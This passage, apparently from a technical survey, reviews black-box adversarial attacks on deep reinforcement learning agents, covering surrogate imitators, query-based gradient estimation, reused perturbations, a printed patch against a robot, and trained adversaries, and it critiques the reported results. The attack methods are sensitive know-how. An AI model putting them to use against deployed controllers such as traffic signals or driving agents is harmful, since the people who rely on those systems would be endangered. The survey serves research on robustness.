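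The imitator did about as much damage as the surrogate agent in all four games, against both DQN and PPO victims. For this kind of attack, observing the victim's actions was therefore nearly as useful as having access to the game. But a surrogate agent combined with a one-step attack is a fairly weak baseline. In later tests by He and colleagues, where the surrogate and victim had different architectures, FGSM through a surrogate lowered the Pong agents' scores by less than 1.5 points.

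Attacks through the value estimator generally needed a larger budget to do the same damage. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the estimator was less accurate because rewards in these games are rare and returns vary widely. The attack's objective may also contribute, since lowering the estimated value does not directly affect which action the agent chooses.

The next-frame predictor was weakest overall, but in Breakout it roughly matched the imitator and the surrogate agent. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to the game's predictability. In Pong, a frame predictor also has to model the opponent's moving paddle, while Breakout has no such independently moving parts. The Breakout result means that an attacker who sees only the frames, and knows neither the goal nor the controls, can sometimes do as much harm as one who trains an agent in the game.

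Maps of the image regions that most affect each model's output support this ranking. In Seaquest, the imitator's map was the closest of the three to the victim's. The value estimator depended less on the victim's submarine and more on the objects around it, and the next-frame predictor depended on everything that moved.

### Why more gradient steps did not help

Inkawhich and colleagues also tried an iterated attack with momentum. At each step it updates a running direction g,

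g ← μ·g + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

and moves the observation along g, where μ sets how much of the earlier direction to keep. The momentum is supposed to prevent overfitting to one model, yet the iterated attack was no more effective than the one-step attack.

Their explanation is that extra steps tailor the perturbation to the surrogate. The imitator, the value estimator and the next-frame predictor all have different losses from the victim, so a perturbation that exploits the details of one loss may be useless against another. Even a surrogate agent with the same loss as the victim has learned from different experience. He et al. likewise attribute poor transfer to perturbations that overfit the surrogate. The recording may add to the problem, because the attack computes only its first gradient on a real observation like those in the recording. It computes later gradients on altered observations, which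 the surrogate was not trained on.

Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation, because the A2C results in the table involve no surrogate. In Qbert, the ten-step attacks using the victim's own gradients still left it with about twice the score that the one-step attacks did. Both kinds of attack maximize a loss at the current time step, and a larger loss does not guarantee a lower return.

### Choosing when to attack

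An attacker who reads all three signals can save perturbations for the moments that matter. In the timed attack of Inkawhich and colleagues, a second frame predictor takes an action as an extra input. At every step, the attacker

1. predicts the next frame for each possible action;
2. estimates the value of each predicted frame;
3. converts the values into positive numbers that add up to 1 (a softmax);
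4. perturbs the current observation only if the largest and smallest of these numbers differ by at least a threshold β.

The threshold skips moments when the choice of action hardly matters. Over 30,000 steps, this rule did much more damage than perturbing at random times with the same imitator gradients. It did less damage than a timed attack that used a surrogate agent, but the surrogate agent also computed that attack's perturbations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from timing.

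Kos and Song had already shown how much timing can matter when the attacker has the victim's own value estimates. They perturbed Pong frames only when the estimated value exceeded 1.4, about 120 times per episode, and the attack remained very effective. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, was much weaker.

### Predicting a sequence of actions

In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) trained an imitator to predict either the next action or the next ten from the victim's previous observations and actions and the current observation. The attacker perturbs only the current observation, because the earlier ones have already reached the victim.

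Zhao and colleagues compare five attacks by whether the attacker has the victim's weights, network structure, training algorithm and training environment. The attacks by Huang and colleagues and by Behzadan and Munir all need the environment, while Lin and colleagues' 2017 timed attack uses the weights and network structure. Only Zhao and colleagues' own attack requires none of the four.

But the table leaves out recordings, and the attack by Zhao and colleagues requires 500 episodes of the victim's observations and actions. A Pong episode can run to 10,000 decisions, so 500 episodes could contain up to five million, about as many as the estimate for Inkawhich and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the network by hand for each game and ran short trials to decide how many past steps to include.

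Against DQN victims, the imitator predicted the next action correctly 93% of the time in CartPole, 86% in Space Invaders and 97% in Pong. For sequences of ten actions, accuracy was 83%, 82% and 97%. In CartPole, a simple task, the agent observes four numbers and chooses between two actions to balance a pole on a cart, so a random guess at the next action would be right half the time.

Zhao and colleagues then used the imitator to compute FGSM and projected gradient descent perturbations, and compared them with Gaussian noise of the same length. In CartPole, the computed perturbations changed the actions of victims trained with DQN, A2C and Rainbow (an extended version of DQN) more often than noise did. But they did not reduce the score significantly more than noise did, in CartPole or in the two Atari games. Zhao and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks on agents were also barely better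 than noise, and that noise should have been the baseline.

It is right to require a noise baseline, but the conclusion about earlier attacks is too broad. Kos and Song used the victim's own gradients and needed perturbations at least ten times smaller than the noise that caused severe damage. The A2C results show equally large differences. The doubt applies to imitation surrogates, where Zhao and colleagues found almost no advantage over noise, but Inkawhich and colleagues found strong attacks on agents that withstand noise.

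The choice of victim may explain part of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues attacked ordinary agents, and in Pong a perturbation of length 0.8 was enough to make the agent fail, with similar results for every method. Spread evenly over 84 by 84 pixels, this is a change of about 0.01 per pixel. Kos and Song's agent tolerated slightly stronger noise. If a victim fails under such weak noise, a well-aimed perturbation can't do much better, and the experiment can't distinguish a good surrogate from a bad one. Inkawhich and colleagues avoided this problem by hardening the victim first. But the two groups also used different networks and recordings, so a weaker surrogate could equally explain the result.

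Zhao and colleagues also noticed that their attacks weakened as an episode went on. They suggest that the attack pushes the victim into unfamiliar states, where the imitator is inaccurate. Forcing one particular bad action is even harder, since the recording may contain no example of the victim taking it.

The ten-action predictions also enabled an attack in which perturbing a single frame changes an action several steps later. Zhao and colleagues trained the imitator on a DQN agent and used it against A2C and Rainbow agents in Space Invaders and Pong. The attack worked better on A2C than on Rainbow, and better in Space Invaders than in Pong. With ε above 0.7, it changed the chosen action more than 70% of the time in every case. However, a change of 0.7 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, and many of the victim's later actions would differ anyway once its trajectory had changed.

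### How few observations are enough

The recordings described so far contain millions of steps. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu started from 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 observations of a CartPole agent. Their attacker has a copy of the environment and sees the victim's rewards as well as its actions, which is more access than an eavesdropper has.

The imitator learns by deep Q-learning from demonstrations. This method combines the ordinary DQN loss, a version that looks ten steps ahead and a penalty on large weights with a term that favours the victim's action:

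max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the victim's action, Q(s, a) is the imitator's estimate of the return after action a, and the margin l is 0 for a_E and 0.8 for every other action. The term is zero only when the imitator's estimate for the victim's action exceeds its estimate for every other action by at least 0.8. The imitator trains on the recording for 5,000 steps, then continues to learn in the attacker's copy of the environment. Behzadan and Hsu show the first 100,000 training steps, which were too few to learn a good policy.

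They then searched for FGSM perturbations (step size 0.01) that changed the imitator's action, and applied each one to the victim. The table shows how many times per 500-step episode, on average, the victim's action also changed.

| Victim | 1,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 5,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.3 | 78.2 | 175.1 |
| A2C | 21.6 | 151.5 | 156.4 |
| PPO | 74.7 | 113.0 | 173.9 |

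With 5,000 observations, the attack changed between 31% and 35% of the victim's decisions. With 1,000, it changed 15% for PPO but less than 1% for DQN. These percentages are not strictly transfer rates, because they also fall when the attacker finds no perturbation that fools the imitator. Behzadan and Hsu report no comparison with random perturbations. This matters in CartPole because the state has only four coordinates, so a perturbation with random signs often gets enough of them right to change the decision.

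In a second experiment, they trained an adversary to decide when to interfere and used the imitator's estimates to identify the worst action. Between 6 and 11 interventions lowered the victim's score by about 480 to 490 points per episode, even when the imitator had learned from only 1,000 observations. But they assumed that every perturbation forces the worst action. A small recording can therefore be enough to choose when to interfere and which action to force, but the transfer results show that it may not be enough to produce a perturbation that works.

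### A control with no surrogate

An uninformed attacker can sometimes do better than random noise, the usual baseline. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, the attacker records two ordinary episodes at a simulated junction in Cologne and uses them to train an imitator of a PPO controller. Given only the traffic on the attacker's own approach, the imitator predicts the signal phase with 79% accuracy, compared with 99% for an imitator given the traffic on all four approaches.

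The attacker then adds imaginary cars to the reported queues on that approach. Average waiting time rises from about 5 seconds to 15 or 16. Randomly inflating the queues, the usual control, raises it only to about 10. But always reporting the longest queue allowed raises it to about 17 seconds without any surrogate. An attacker who has the controller's own gradients but is limited to the same kind of false report also reaches about 17.

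The surrogate adds so little because the attacker can change only two numbers, one for each lane, and can only increase them. The direction of the change is therefore known in advance, and a gradient adds almost nothing. The surrogate still helps the attacker choose whom to delay, since they can use it to favour phases that serve their own approach and make the others wait.

### Watching compared with querying

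All these imitators learn from inputs that the victim received during normal operation. Inkawhich and colleagues compare their imitator to the substitute model of Papernot and colleagues, whose attacker could choose which images the victim labelled. An eavesdropper cannot choose the victim's inputs, and neither can the attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), who works from recorded demonstrations.

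This limits what an imitator can learn from a recording. If a pixel is black in every recorded frame, the recording doesn't show how the victim would respond if that pixel were slightly brighter, so the imitator's gradient there depends on its own starting weights and design. But an attack that changes every pixel by ε also changes that one. An attacker who can submit inputs could brighten the pixel and see what the victim does.

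Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, study an attacker with intermediate access. The attacker can choose the situations the victim starts in, for example by placing a robot in a particular room, but cannot alter what the victim observes. The attacker sees the victim's actions but no scores.

The attacker first identifies the victim's training algorithm. For each task, Chen, Guo and colleagues trained 50 agents with each of five algorithms and recorded 50 action sequences from every agent. A classifier trained on these sequences identified the correct algorithm for an average of 82.4% of CartPole sequences, ranging from 54% for ACER agents to 99% for PPO agents. The attacker then uses the identified algorithm to train an imitator, along with a second network that tries to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the victim's.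 The imitator is trained until the second network can't tell them apart. This requires access to the environment and about as many resources as training an agent from scratch. The attacker also needs to train the 250 agents used for the classifier.

In Pong, FGSM perturbations transferred more often from an imitator that shared the victim's algorithm than from agents trained with other algorithms. All the perturbations had the same budget, so noise alone cannot explain the difference. But that budget, ε = 0.15, was three times the level at which random noise severely damaged Kos and Song's Pong agent, and Chen, Guo and colleagues report no random-noise control. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of surrogate mattered, but not how much of the total success was due to transfer.

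## Querying the victim at every step

An attacker who can submit inputs to the victim can estimate its gradient from the outputs, without training a surrogate. Pan and colleagues took this method from Bhagoji and colleagues' work on image classifiers and applied it to trained agents. They compared it with Huang and colleagues' black-box attack, which relies on transfer from a surrogate agent.

The attacks targeted five victim agents in simulation. Three used DQN, one each for the Atari games Pong and Enduro and the driving simulator TORCS. The other two controlled the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper using deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions such as the torque on a joint. DDPG trains an actor network, which outputs the action, and a critic network, which estimates the future reward of taking it.

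### Estimating the gradient

The attacker first finds a_bad, the action with the lowest estimated value Q(s, a) at the current observation s. A loss L then measures how far the victim is from choosing it:

- discrete actions: L(s) = −log π(a_bad | s)
- continuous actions: L(s) = ‖π(s) − a_bad‖²

In the first formula π gives a probability, and in the second it gives the action itself. DQN produces values instead of probabilities, so Pan and colleagues convert them with a softmax. Their printed formula then keeps only the top-ranked action. This is probably a slip, because a small change in the observation usually leaves that action, and therefore L, unchanged.

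The attacker estimates the slope of L along each coordinate i with the central difference:

∂L/∂sᵢ ≈ [L(s + h·eᵢ) − L(s − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For a smooth loss, the error shrinks in proportion to h². The attack then perturbs the observation in the direction that lowers L, which steers the victim toward the action with the worst estimated value. Huang and colleagues' attack only makes the victim less likely to take its preferred action, without targeting a particular alternative.

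An attack that makes two queries per coordinate needs 56,448 queries for four stacked Atari frames. Pan and colleagues report 14,112, the count for one frame, although their Atari networks read four channels. Their TORCS network reads twelve, which would require 169,344 queries. The reported figure is correct if the attacker adds the same pattern to every channel, because one pair of queries can then raise and lower a pixel in all channels at once. The paper doesn't specify whether the attack worked this way.

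The number of queries is a problem only for large observations. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020) applies the same estimator to a delivery vehicle's controller, which reads only a few numbers, and calls the burden insignificant. The standard version of Hopper has 11 numbers in each observation and HalfCheetah has 17, so the estimator needs 22 queries for Hopper and 34 for HalfCheetah.

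### Following large gradients to their neighbours

To reduce the count for images, Pan and colleagues used the fact that image networks tend to respond to patches, so pixels with large gradients lie close together. Their adaptive sampling method works as follows:

1. Pick some pixels at random and estimate the gradient at each.
2. Keep the pixels where the gradient's size is at least a threshold θ.
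3. Estimate the gradient at the neighbours of those pixels, skipping any pixel already done.
4. Keep the large ones among the neighbours, and repeat for n rounds.

Every pixel that the search never reaches keeps an estimate of zero. In TORCS at ε = 0.05, the method used these numbers of queries per frame:

| Rounds | Queries | Share of 14,112 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,233 | 9% |
| 20 | 2,042 | 14% |
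| 40 | 3,513 | 25% |
| 100 | 5,926 | 42% |

The number of queries per round falls from about 80 between rounds 10 and 20 to about 40 after round 40. This fits the paper's formal definition, which gives each pixel only one neighbour, the next in order, so the list of pixels to follow can shrink from round to round but never grow.

Pan and colleagues prove that adaptive sampling finds large gradients at a higher rate than random sampling if a neighbour of a large-gradient pixel is more likely than a random pixel to have a large gradient. If 10% of all pixels have large gradients, for example, more than 10% of these neighbours must have them. The proof also assumes that gradients change by a limited amount between neighbours and that the probabilities stay the same throughout the search.

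A second result limits the total error of the estimate. With S large-gradient pixels out of d, the error is at most

S·C·h² + (d − S)·θ

for some constant C. The first term comes from the central difference and the second from treating small gradients as zero. This bound requires the search to have found every large gradient, which the method cannot ensure, since it can miss a whole cluster if none of the starting pixels leads there. Neither result says how much the victim's return will fall.

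The idea of a neighbour also makes sense only for images. A robot's observation is a list of numbers in which a joint angle may sit next to an unrelated speed, and with 11 or 17 numbers there are few queries to save.

### Reusing one perturbation

Adaptive sampling still has to query the victim anew at every frame. The sequential attack avoids this by relying on the similarity between frames:

1. Leave the first k frames unaltered and estimate the gradient on each.
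2. Average the gradients and compute one perturbation from the average.
3. Add this perturbation to every later frame, without further queries.

The attacker can reduce queries further by estimating gradients on only some of the first k frames. Pan and colleagues choose the 20% in which the victim's action values have the highest variance. If three actions have values of 5, 5 and 5, the choice between them makes no difference, but if the values are 9, 5 and 1, the variance is 16 and the worst action is worth 8 less than the best. Inkawhich and colleagues used a similar signal to decide which frames to perturb, rather than which to learn from.

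They also offer a proof that altering a high-variance observation lowers the return more than altering a low-variance one. The proof assumes that the wrong action causes a larger loss when the variance is higher, which isn't always true, and it requires a condition on how much later rewards count. It also concerns attacks that alter the selected frames, whereas the sequential attack alters later ones instead, so the evidence for this selection rule is experimental.

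### Results in the driving simulator

The table gives the TORCS agent's score over the first 500 frames, which was 571.4 without an attack. Each query total is the reported number of queries per frame times the number of frames queried, assuming the episode lasts all 500 frames. The last column gives Pan and colleagues' rating of whether the attack runs in real time.

| Attack | Victim queries | Score, ε = 0.05 | Score, ε = 0.10 | Real time |
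|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, white-box | none beyond gradients | 5.8 | 5.9 | yes |
| FGSM, surrogate agent | 0 | 45.2 | 18.6 | yes |
| Finite differences, every frame | 7.1 million | 11.9 | 14.9 | too slow |
| Adaptive, 10 rounds, every frame | 0.6 million | 220.6 | 22.3 | slow |
| Adaptive, 40 rounds, every frame | 1.8 million | 43.2 | 18.9 | slow |
| Sequential, first 10 frames | 141,000 | 9.4 | 8.5 | yes |
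| Sequential, first 60 frames | 847,000 | 27.4 | 24.6 | yes |
| Sequential, 12 highest-variance of 60 | 169,000 | 30.3 | 22.6 | yes |
| Sequential, 12 lowest-variance of 60 | 169,000 | 302.5 | 271.7 | yes |
| Sequential, 2 highest-variance of 10 | 28,000 | 400.8 | 386.6 | yes |
| Sequential and adaptive, 12 of 60, 40 rounds | 42,000 | 334.4 | 136.7 | yes |
| Sequential and adaptive, 12 of 60, 100 rounds | 71,000 | 28.7 | 28.2 | yes |
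| Random noise after frame 10 | 0 | 581.7 | 583.6 | not rated |

Random noise did not lower the score at all, so the damage came from the direction of the perturbations and not their size.

Querying at every frame gained little over transfer. At ε = 0.05, finite differences removed 98% of the score and the surrogate removed 92%. At ε = 0.10, both removed about 97%. Pan and colleagues don't report how many environment steps the surrogate's training took, so we can't exactly compare the resources the two attacks need.

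In this task, one fixed pattern was enough to make the driving agent fail. The sequential attack on the first ten frames did slightly more damage than finite differences at every frame and used a fiftieth of the queries. It also nearly matched its white-box counterpart, which uses exact gradients on the same ten frames and left a score of 8.6 at both budgets.

Frame selection made a clear difference when the number of frames was the same. Attacking the 12 highest-variance frames led to a score of 30.3, compared with 302.5 for the 12 lowest-variance frames. However, attacking the first ten frames took fewer queries than attacking the 12 selected ones and left a lower score. Part of that gap comes from the set-up, because the car drives undisturbed for 60 frames in one case and for 10 in the other.

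The two ways of saving queries also combine less well than their separate results suggest. Forty rounds of adaptive sampling worked well when the attacker ran them at every frame. But when the attacker reused a perturbation computed with 40 rounds at ε = 0.05, the agent kept more than half of its score, and it took 100 rounds to bring the score below 30. A likely reason is that a fresh estimate only has to cover the pixels that matter in one frame, while a reused one misses the same pixels for the rest of the episode.

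### Results in the other environments

In the other four environments, the sequential attack selected 12 of the first 60 frames and ran 100 rounds of adaptive sampling on each.

| Victim | ε | No attack | Finite differences | Sequential and adaptive | FGSM, surrogate | FGSM, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 and 0.01 | 6.0 | −13.0 | −9.0 | −14.0 | −14.0 |
| Enduro | 0.005 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
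| Enduro | 0.01 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 | 8,257.1 | 6,173.8 | 8,263.6 | 2,149.7 | 3,447.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 8,257.1 | 1,273.6 | 1,498.4 | 1,021.5 | 980.1 |
| Hopper | 0.005 | 3,061.4 | 1,731.2 | 1,843.5 | 1,736.8 | 1,703.0 |
| Hopper | 0.01 | 3,061.4 | 1,711.3 | 1,718.8 | 1,694.4 | 1,687.2 |

Transfer did about as well as finite differences in most rows and much better on HalfCheetah at the smaller budget. In Pong it matched the white-box attack, which it did not do in later tests by He and colleagues. The difference may be because Pan and colleagues' surrogates were trained with the same algorithm as the victim.

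The reused perturbation was weaker than the other attacks throughout and had no effect on HalfCheetah at ε = 0.005. A running robot's observations change with every stride, so the same perturbation may help it in one phase and harm it in the next. The length of the opening also matters. In the 2019 preprint, Pan and colleagues report that 10 frames were enough for a strong attack in Pong, while 160 worked better than 10 or 60 in Enduro. The query totals leave out the trial episodes an attacker would need to find the right number.

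Pan and colleagues label all the robot scores as returns over 500 frames, but the scores without an attack equal the ones they report elsewhere for full episodes of 1,000 steps. HalfCheetah's attacked scores must also cover full episodes, since one is 8,263.6, which is too high for 500 steps. If Hopper's attacked scores covered only 500 steps, they would show no damage, because an undisturbed Hopper would earn about 1,530 in that time. The table also has no random-noise control and doesn't give the spread between runs, so small differences within a row mean little.

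The finite-difference result for HalfCheetah at ε = 0.005 is odd as well. With so few coordinates, the estimated gradient should be nearly exact, yet the attack lowered the score by only a quarter, while the white-box attack lowered it by more than half. This may be because the two attacks use different losses. Pushing the robot toward the action with the worst estimated value isn't necessarily the best way to lower its score.

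### What counts as real time

Pan and colleagues do not publish running times in seconds, only the ratings in the first results table. In the preprint, they had rated adaptive sampling "too slow" as well.

In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) report that earlier attacks take about 1.8 milliseconds and that adding a perturbation prepared in advance takes 0.027 milliseconds. Both fit within the 16.7 milliseconds between frames of a camera running at 60 frames a second. An attacker making 14,112 queries in that interval would have 1.2 microseconds for each. If a query takes half a millisecond and the attacker makes them one at a time, a single estimate takes seven seconds, or more than 400 frames.

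Running queries in parallel would save time. Central differences don't depend on one another, so an attacker with a private copy of the victim could evaluate thousands at once. Adaptive sampling allows less parallelism because each round depends on the one before. If the attacker queries an online service with a delay of 20 milliseconds per exchange, 100 rounds would take two seconds even if the service answered each round's queries together.

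The sequential attack can run in real time only after its perturbation is ready. Before that, the attacker must finish 141,000 queries on the first ten frames while the car keeps moving. Tekgul and colleagues criticize even the white-box version because it has to pause the task in every episode to compute the perturbation. An attacker can't pause real traffic the way a researcher can pause a simulator.

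Their solution is to record one episode, compute the perturbation offline and reuse it in all later episodes. In Breakout, Freeway and Pong, these perturbations could remove the entire return at ε = 0.01. Their attacker copies the victim's weights, so this is a white-box result. An attacker limited to queries could estimate the same averaged gradient offline, and the close match between estimated and exact gradients in TORCS suggests that this would often work.

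The victim keeps the last few frames in memory, so an attacker who computes a new perturbation for the whole stack would have to alter frames that have already arrived. A fixed pattern also avoids this problem, so Tekgul and colleagues include a variant that adds the same pattern to each frame as it comes in.

### A printed patch on a real robot

Pan and colleagues also prepared a perturbation in advance for a physical robot. They trained a DQN agent to drive a small Anki Vector robot around a closed playground, rewarding it for moving forward and penalizing it for collisions. They used the sequential and adaptive method to compute an image that would make the agent choose its worst action, and printed a patch from it.

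A print looks different to the camera from the original file, so they optimized the image over random crops, rotations and changes of brightness and contrast. Each evaluation of the loss takes one query for every combination of crop and transformation. They do not report the total number of queries.

With the patch directly in front of the robot, the attack succeeded at 50% of the 50 viewing angles, compared with 55% for a white-box patch, which is computed from the agent's own gradients. With the patch to the left, right, above or below, success fell to between 29% and 38%, compared with 33% to 48% for the white-box patch. No test with an ordinary printed picture was reported, so some of these successes may be due simply to an unfamiliar object being in view.

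With the patch, the attacker doesn't need write access to the observation channel and doesn't have to query the victim during the attack. This makes the patch more practical than the digital versions, but it is plainly visible.

### What query access has to include

In their table of assumptions, Pan and colleagues list the same access for every finite-difference variant: the attacker can query the policy but doesn't know its architecture or parameters. In practice, querying has three separate requirements, and the two deployments that Pan and colleagues describe as realistic meet those requirements to different degrees.

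| Need | Agent shipped as an executable | Agent offered as an online service |
|---|---|---|
| Scores or values for the actions | only if the program exposes them | only if the service returns them |
| Many trials on one observation | yes, if the attacker can feed inputs to the copy | yes, if the service treats each request separately |
| An answer before the next step | depends on the attacker's hardware | limited by network delay and request limits |

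An executable allows unlimited private trials, but it may output only an action. An attacker who can read the values from the program's memory could probably extract the weights as well, and would then not need to estimate gradients. An online service hides its weights more securely, but its operator can charge for requests, limit them or notice 14,112 nearly identical images. If the service stores earlier frames, each trial also changes its state before the next one.

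In both cases, the attacker queries one copy of the agent to attack another. To compute a perturbation for the current frame, they still have to read the victim's observation and send it to the copy, and they have to apply the perturbation before the victim acts.

If a DQN agent returns only its chosen action, almost every central difference is zero, as in the four-number example. The attacker also can't tell which action is worst or which frames have high variance.

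Schott and colleagues list several query methods designed to need only the label, including Boundary Attack, RayS and GeoDA. These methods search for a nearby input where the decision changes, so they could find a perturbation that switches the agent's action, but not necessarily to a harmful one.

An attacker learns more from continuous actions. The loss for HalfCheetah and Hopper depends only on the action that the actor outputs, so central differences still work without any values. However, the attacker needs the critic to find the target a_bad, and a deployed controller can run without its critic. The attacker could instead choose a target by hand, such as full torque in the wrong direction. An attacker who only tries to move the action away from its present value has to start from a slightly altered observation. At the original observation, the squared distance is zero and grows about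 equally in both directions, so the results of the two queries cancel out.

An attacker who receives scores can also use fewer queries. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) uses a black-box search to find the perturbation that most changes the policy's output, and changes only a fraction of the state. Among newer image attacks, SimBA searches one coordinate at a time and Square tries structured random patterns. In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested both on simulated robots controlled from images. Both attacks must finish their queries before the next frame arrives.

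The scores could instead train a surrogate. In the preprint, Pan and colleagues collected the victim's action values on a set of observations and fitted an imitator to them by minimizing

Σₐ p(a) · log[ p(a) / q(a) ]

where p is the softmax of the victim's values divided by a constant τ, and q is the softmax of the imitator's values. These values carry more information than the recorded actions available to an eavesdropper, since they rank every action at every observation. In TORCS, the imitator's perturbations did more damage than those from an independently trained agent, whether or not the imitator shared the victim's architecture. Pan and colleagues rated this attack as real-time because all its queries come before the attack, but left it out of the 2022 paper.

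## Adversaries trained by trial and error against the victim

An attacker who queries the victim can find out how a perturbation changes the victim's next action, but not how much that change will reduce its later return. To measure this reduction, the attacker can perturb the victim while it performs its task and record the rewards that follow. The attacker can use reinforcement learning to turn this trial and error into an attack, by training a second policy, the learned adversary, that chooses the perturbations and receives more reward when the victim receives less.

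### The attacker's decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, start from a lemma in their earlier work. If the victim's policy π no longer changes, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. Choosing perturbations is then a Markov decision process in its own right:

- the state is the true observation s;
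- the action is the false observation ŝ shown to the victim, which must lie within ε of s;
- the reward is −r, where r is the victim's reward;
- the next state depends on how the victim responds to ŝ.

The last item has a simple formula:

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)

The victim chooses its action a from ŝ, but the next state depends on s and a. Suppose turning left in s leads into a trap, and the victim turns left with probability 0.1 when it sees s. Showing it a certain permitted ŝ instead raises the probability that it turns left, and so enters the trap, to 0.8.

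Under mild conditions, a Markov decision process has an optimal policy. Here that policy is the optimal adversary, which lowers the victim's expected return as far as the budget allows, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for it. The argument requires a fixed victim, because if the victim kept learning, the probabilities p̂ would change while the adversary was training.

Zhang and colleagues train the adversary with PPO. The adversary's network takes s as input and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the budget and passes to the victim. After the victim acts, the program stores the observation, the perturbation, the negated reward and the next observation. PPO updates the adversary after each batch of these records.

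A small grid with one target and several traps illustrates the method. The agent has no neural network, only a table with the best move for each cell, and it reaches the target easily. The adversary may report any neighbouring cell as the agent's position. The trained adversary steers the agent into a trap repeatedly, so the agent's losses have no limit. Gradient attacks exploit the sensitivity of neural networks to small changes, but this agent fails because its plan relies on knowing its position.

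### Results on four simulated robots

The main victims were PPO controllers for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Zhang and colleagues trained the first three for 2 million environment steps and Ant, whose observation has 111 numbers, for 10 million. Because training results vary, they trained 21 controllers for each set-up and reported the one with median robustness.

The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. The "action difference" attack searches for the observation that changes the victim's action most. In its imitator version, which follows Inkawhich and colleagues, the attacker trains a copy of the victim on 100 recorded episodes and computes the perturbation on that copy. Robust Sarsa trains a critic and uses the victim's gradients to push the victim toward actions that the critic rates poorly.

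| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | Action difference, white-box | Action difference, imitator | Robust Sarsa, white-box | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 2,234 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 2,786 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 1,637 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 3,668 | 268 | −872 |

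The learned adversary did the most damage to all four robots, although it had no access to the victims' gradients. It made HalfCheetah and Ant move in the wrong direction, which gave them negative returns, whereas the earlier attacks only made them stop.

The two action-difference columns help explain why the imitator did so much less damage. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, its perturbations transferred well and were about as damaging as those computed from the victim's own gradients. The attack was still weak because changing the action as much as possible at every step is not a very good way to lower the return. On Hopper and Ant, transfer was a problem too, and the Hopper imitator did no better than noise.

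The comparison somewhat favours the learned adversary, because Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries per victim with different settings and reported the most damaging one, but chose the Robust Sarsa result from 30 critics. Robust Sarsa still sometimes did more damage. A Walker2d controller with a memory of past observations scored 1,259 under Robust Sarsa and 1,523 under the best learned adversary.

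The search can therefore miss the optimum. A later attack, PA-AD, which also uses the victim's gradients, lowered Hopper's return to 160 and Ant's to −2,580 under the same budgets (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*). The learned adversary remained stronger on HalfCheetah. The returns it achieved show how badly a victim can do, but the true worst case may be much lower.

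Zhang and colleagues also attacked controllers trained to change their actions less when the observation changes slightly. Against this defence, the imitator attack removed less than 1% of the return on HalfCheetah and 5% on Ant, while the learned adversary removed 17% and 41%. On Hopper, the imitator attack removed 32% and the learned adversary 71%.

### What the training requires

The attacker does not need the victim's parameters, gradients or action scores, or even to see its actions. However, the attacker must read the true observation at every step, replace it, and receive the victim's reward. If a robot's reward is hidden, the attacker could use distance travelled or the number of falls instead.

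Each training step adds to both preparation counts. Zhang and colleagues do not state how long they trained each adversary. If each took 2 million steps, as the Hopper controller did, the full search over 100 to 200 adversaries would take 200 to 400 million steps. That is at least as many as Huang and colleagues used to train one of their TRPO or A3C agents. An attacker satisfied with one reasonably good adversary could stop much sooner.

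Once trained, the adversary needs no further queries. It computes each perturbation in a single pass through a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which is fast enough for real-time use.

Training the adversary is hard to hide because the attacker interferes with the victim from the first step, whereas an eavesdropper can record a robot in normal operation. If episodes last at most 1,000 steps, 2 million steps of training take at least 2,000 episodes, and the victim fails in many of them. At 20 decisions a second, this would take about 28 hours. The method is therefore most realistic for an attacker with a private copy of the victim and a simulator. An attacker with only an imitator of the victim could train the adversary against the imitator, but the attack would again have to transfer to the real victim.

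### Why images are harder

The adversary must choose one number for each coordinate of the observation, which means 11 numbers in Hopper and 28,224 in an Atari game. Sun and colleagues tested Zhang and colleagues' method on Atari agents, giving it as many training steps as PA-AD. The table shows some of the scores, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

| Game and victim | ε | No attack | Random noise | Learned adversary | PA-AD, white-box |
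|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, DQN | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong, DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Breakout, A2C | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 353 | 44 |
| Pong, A2C | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | 20 | −13 |

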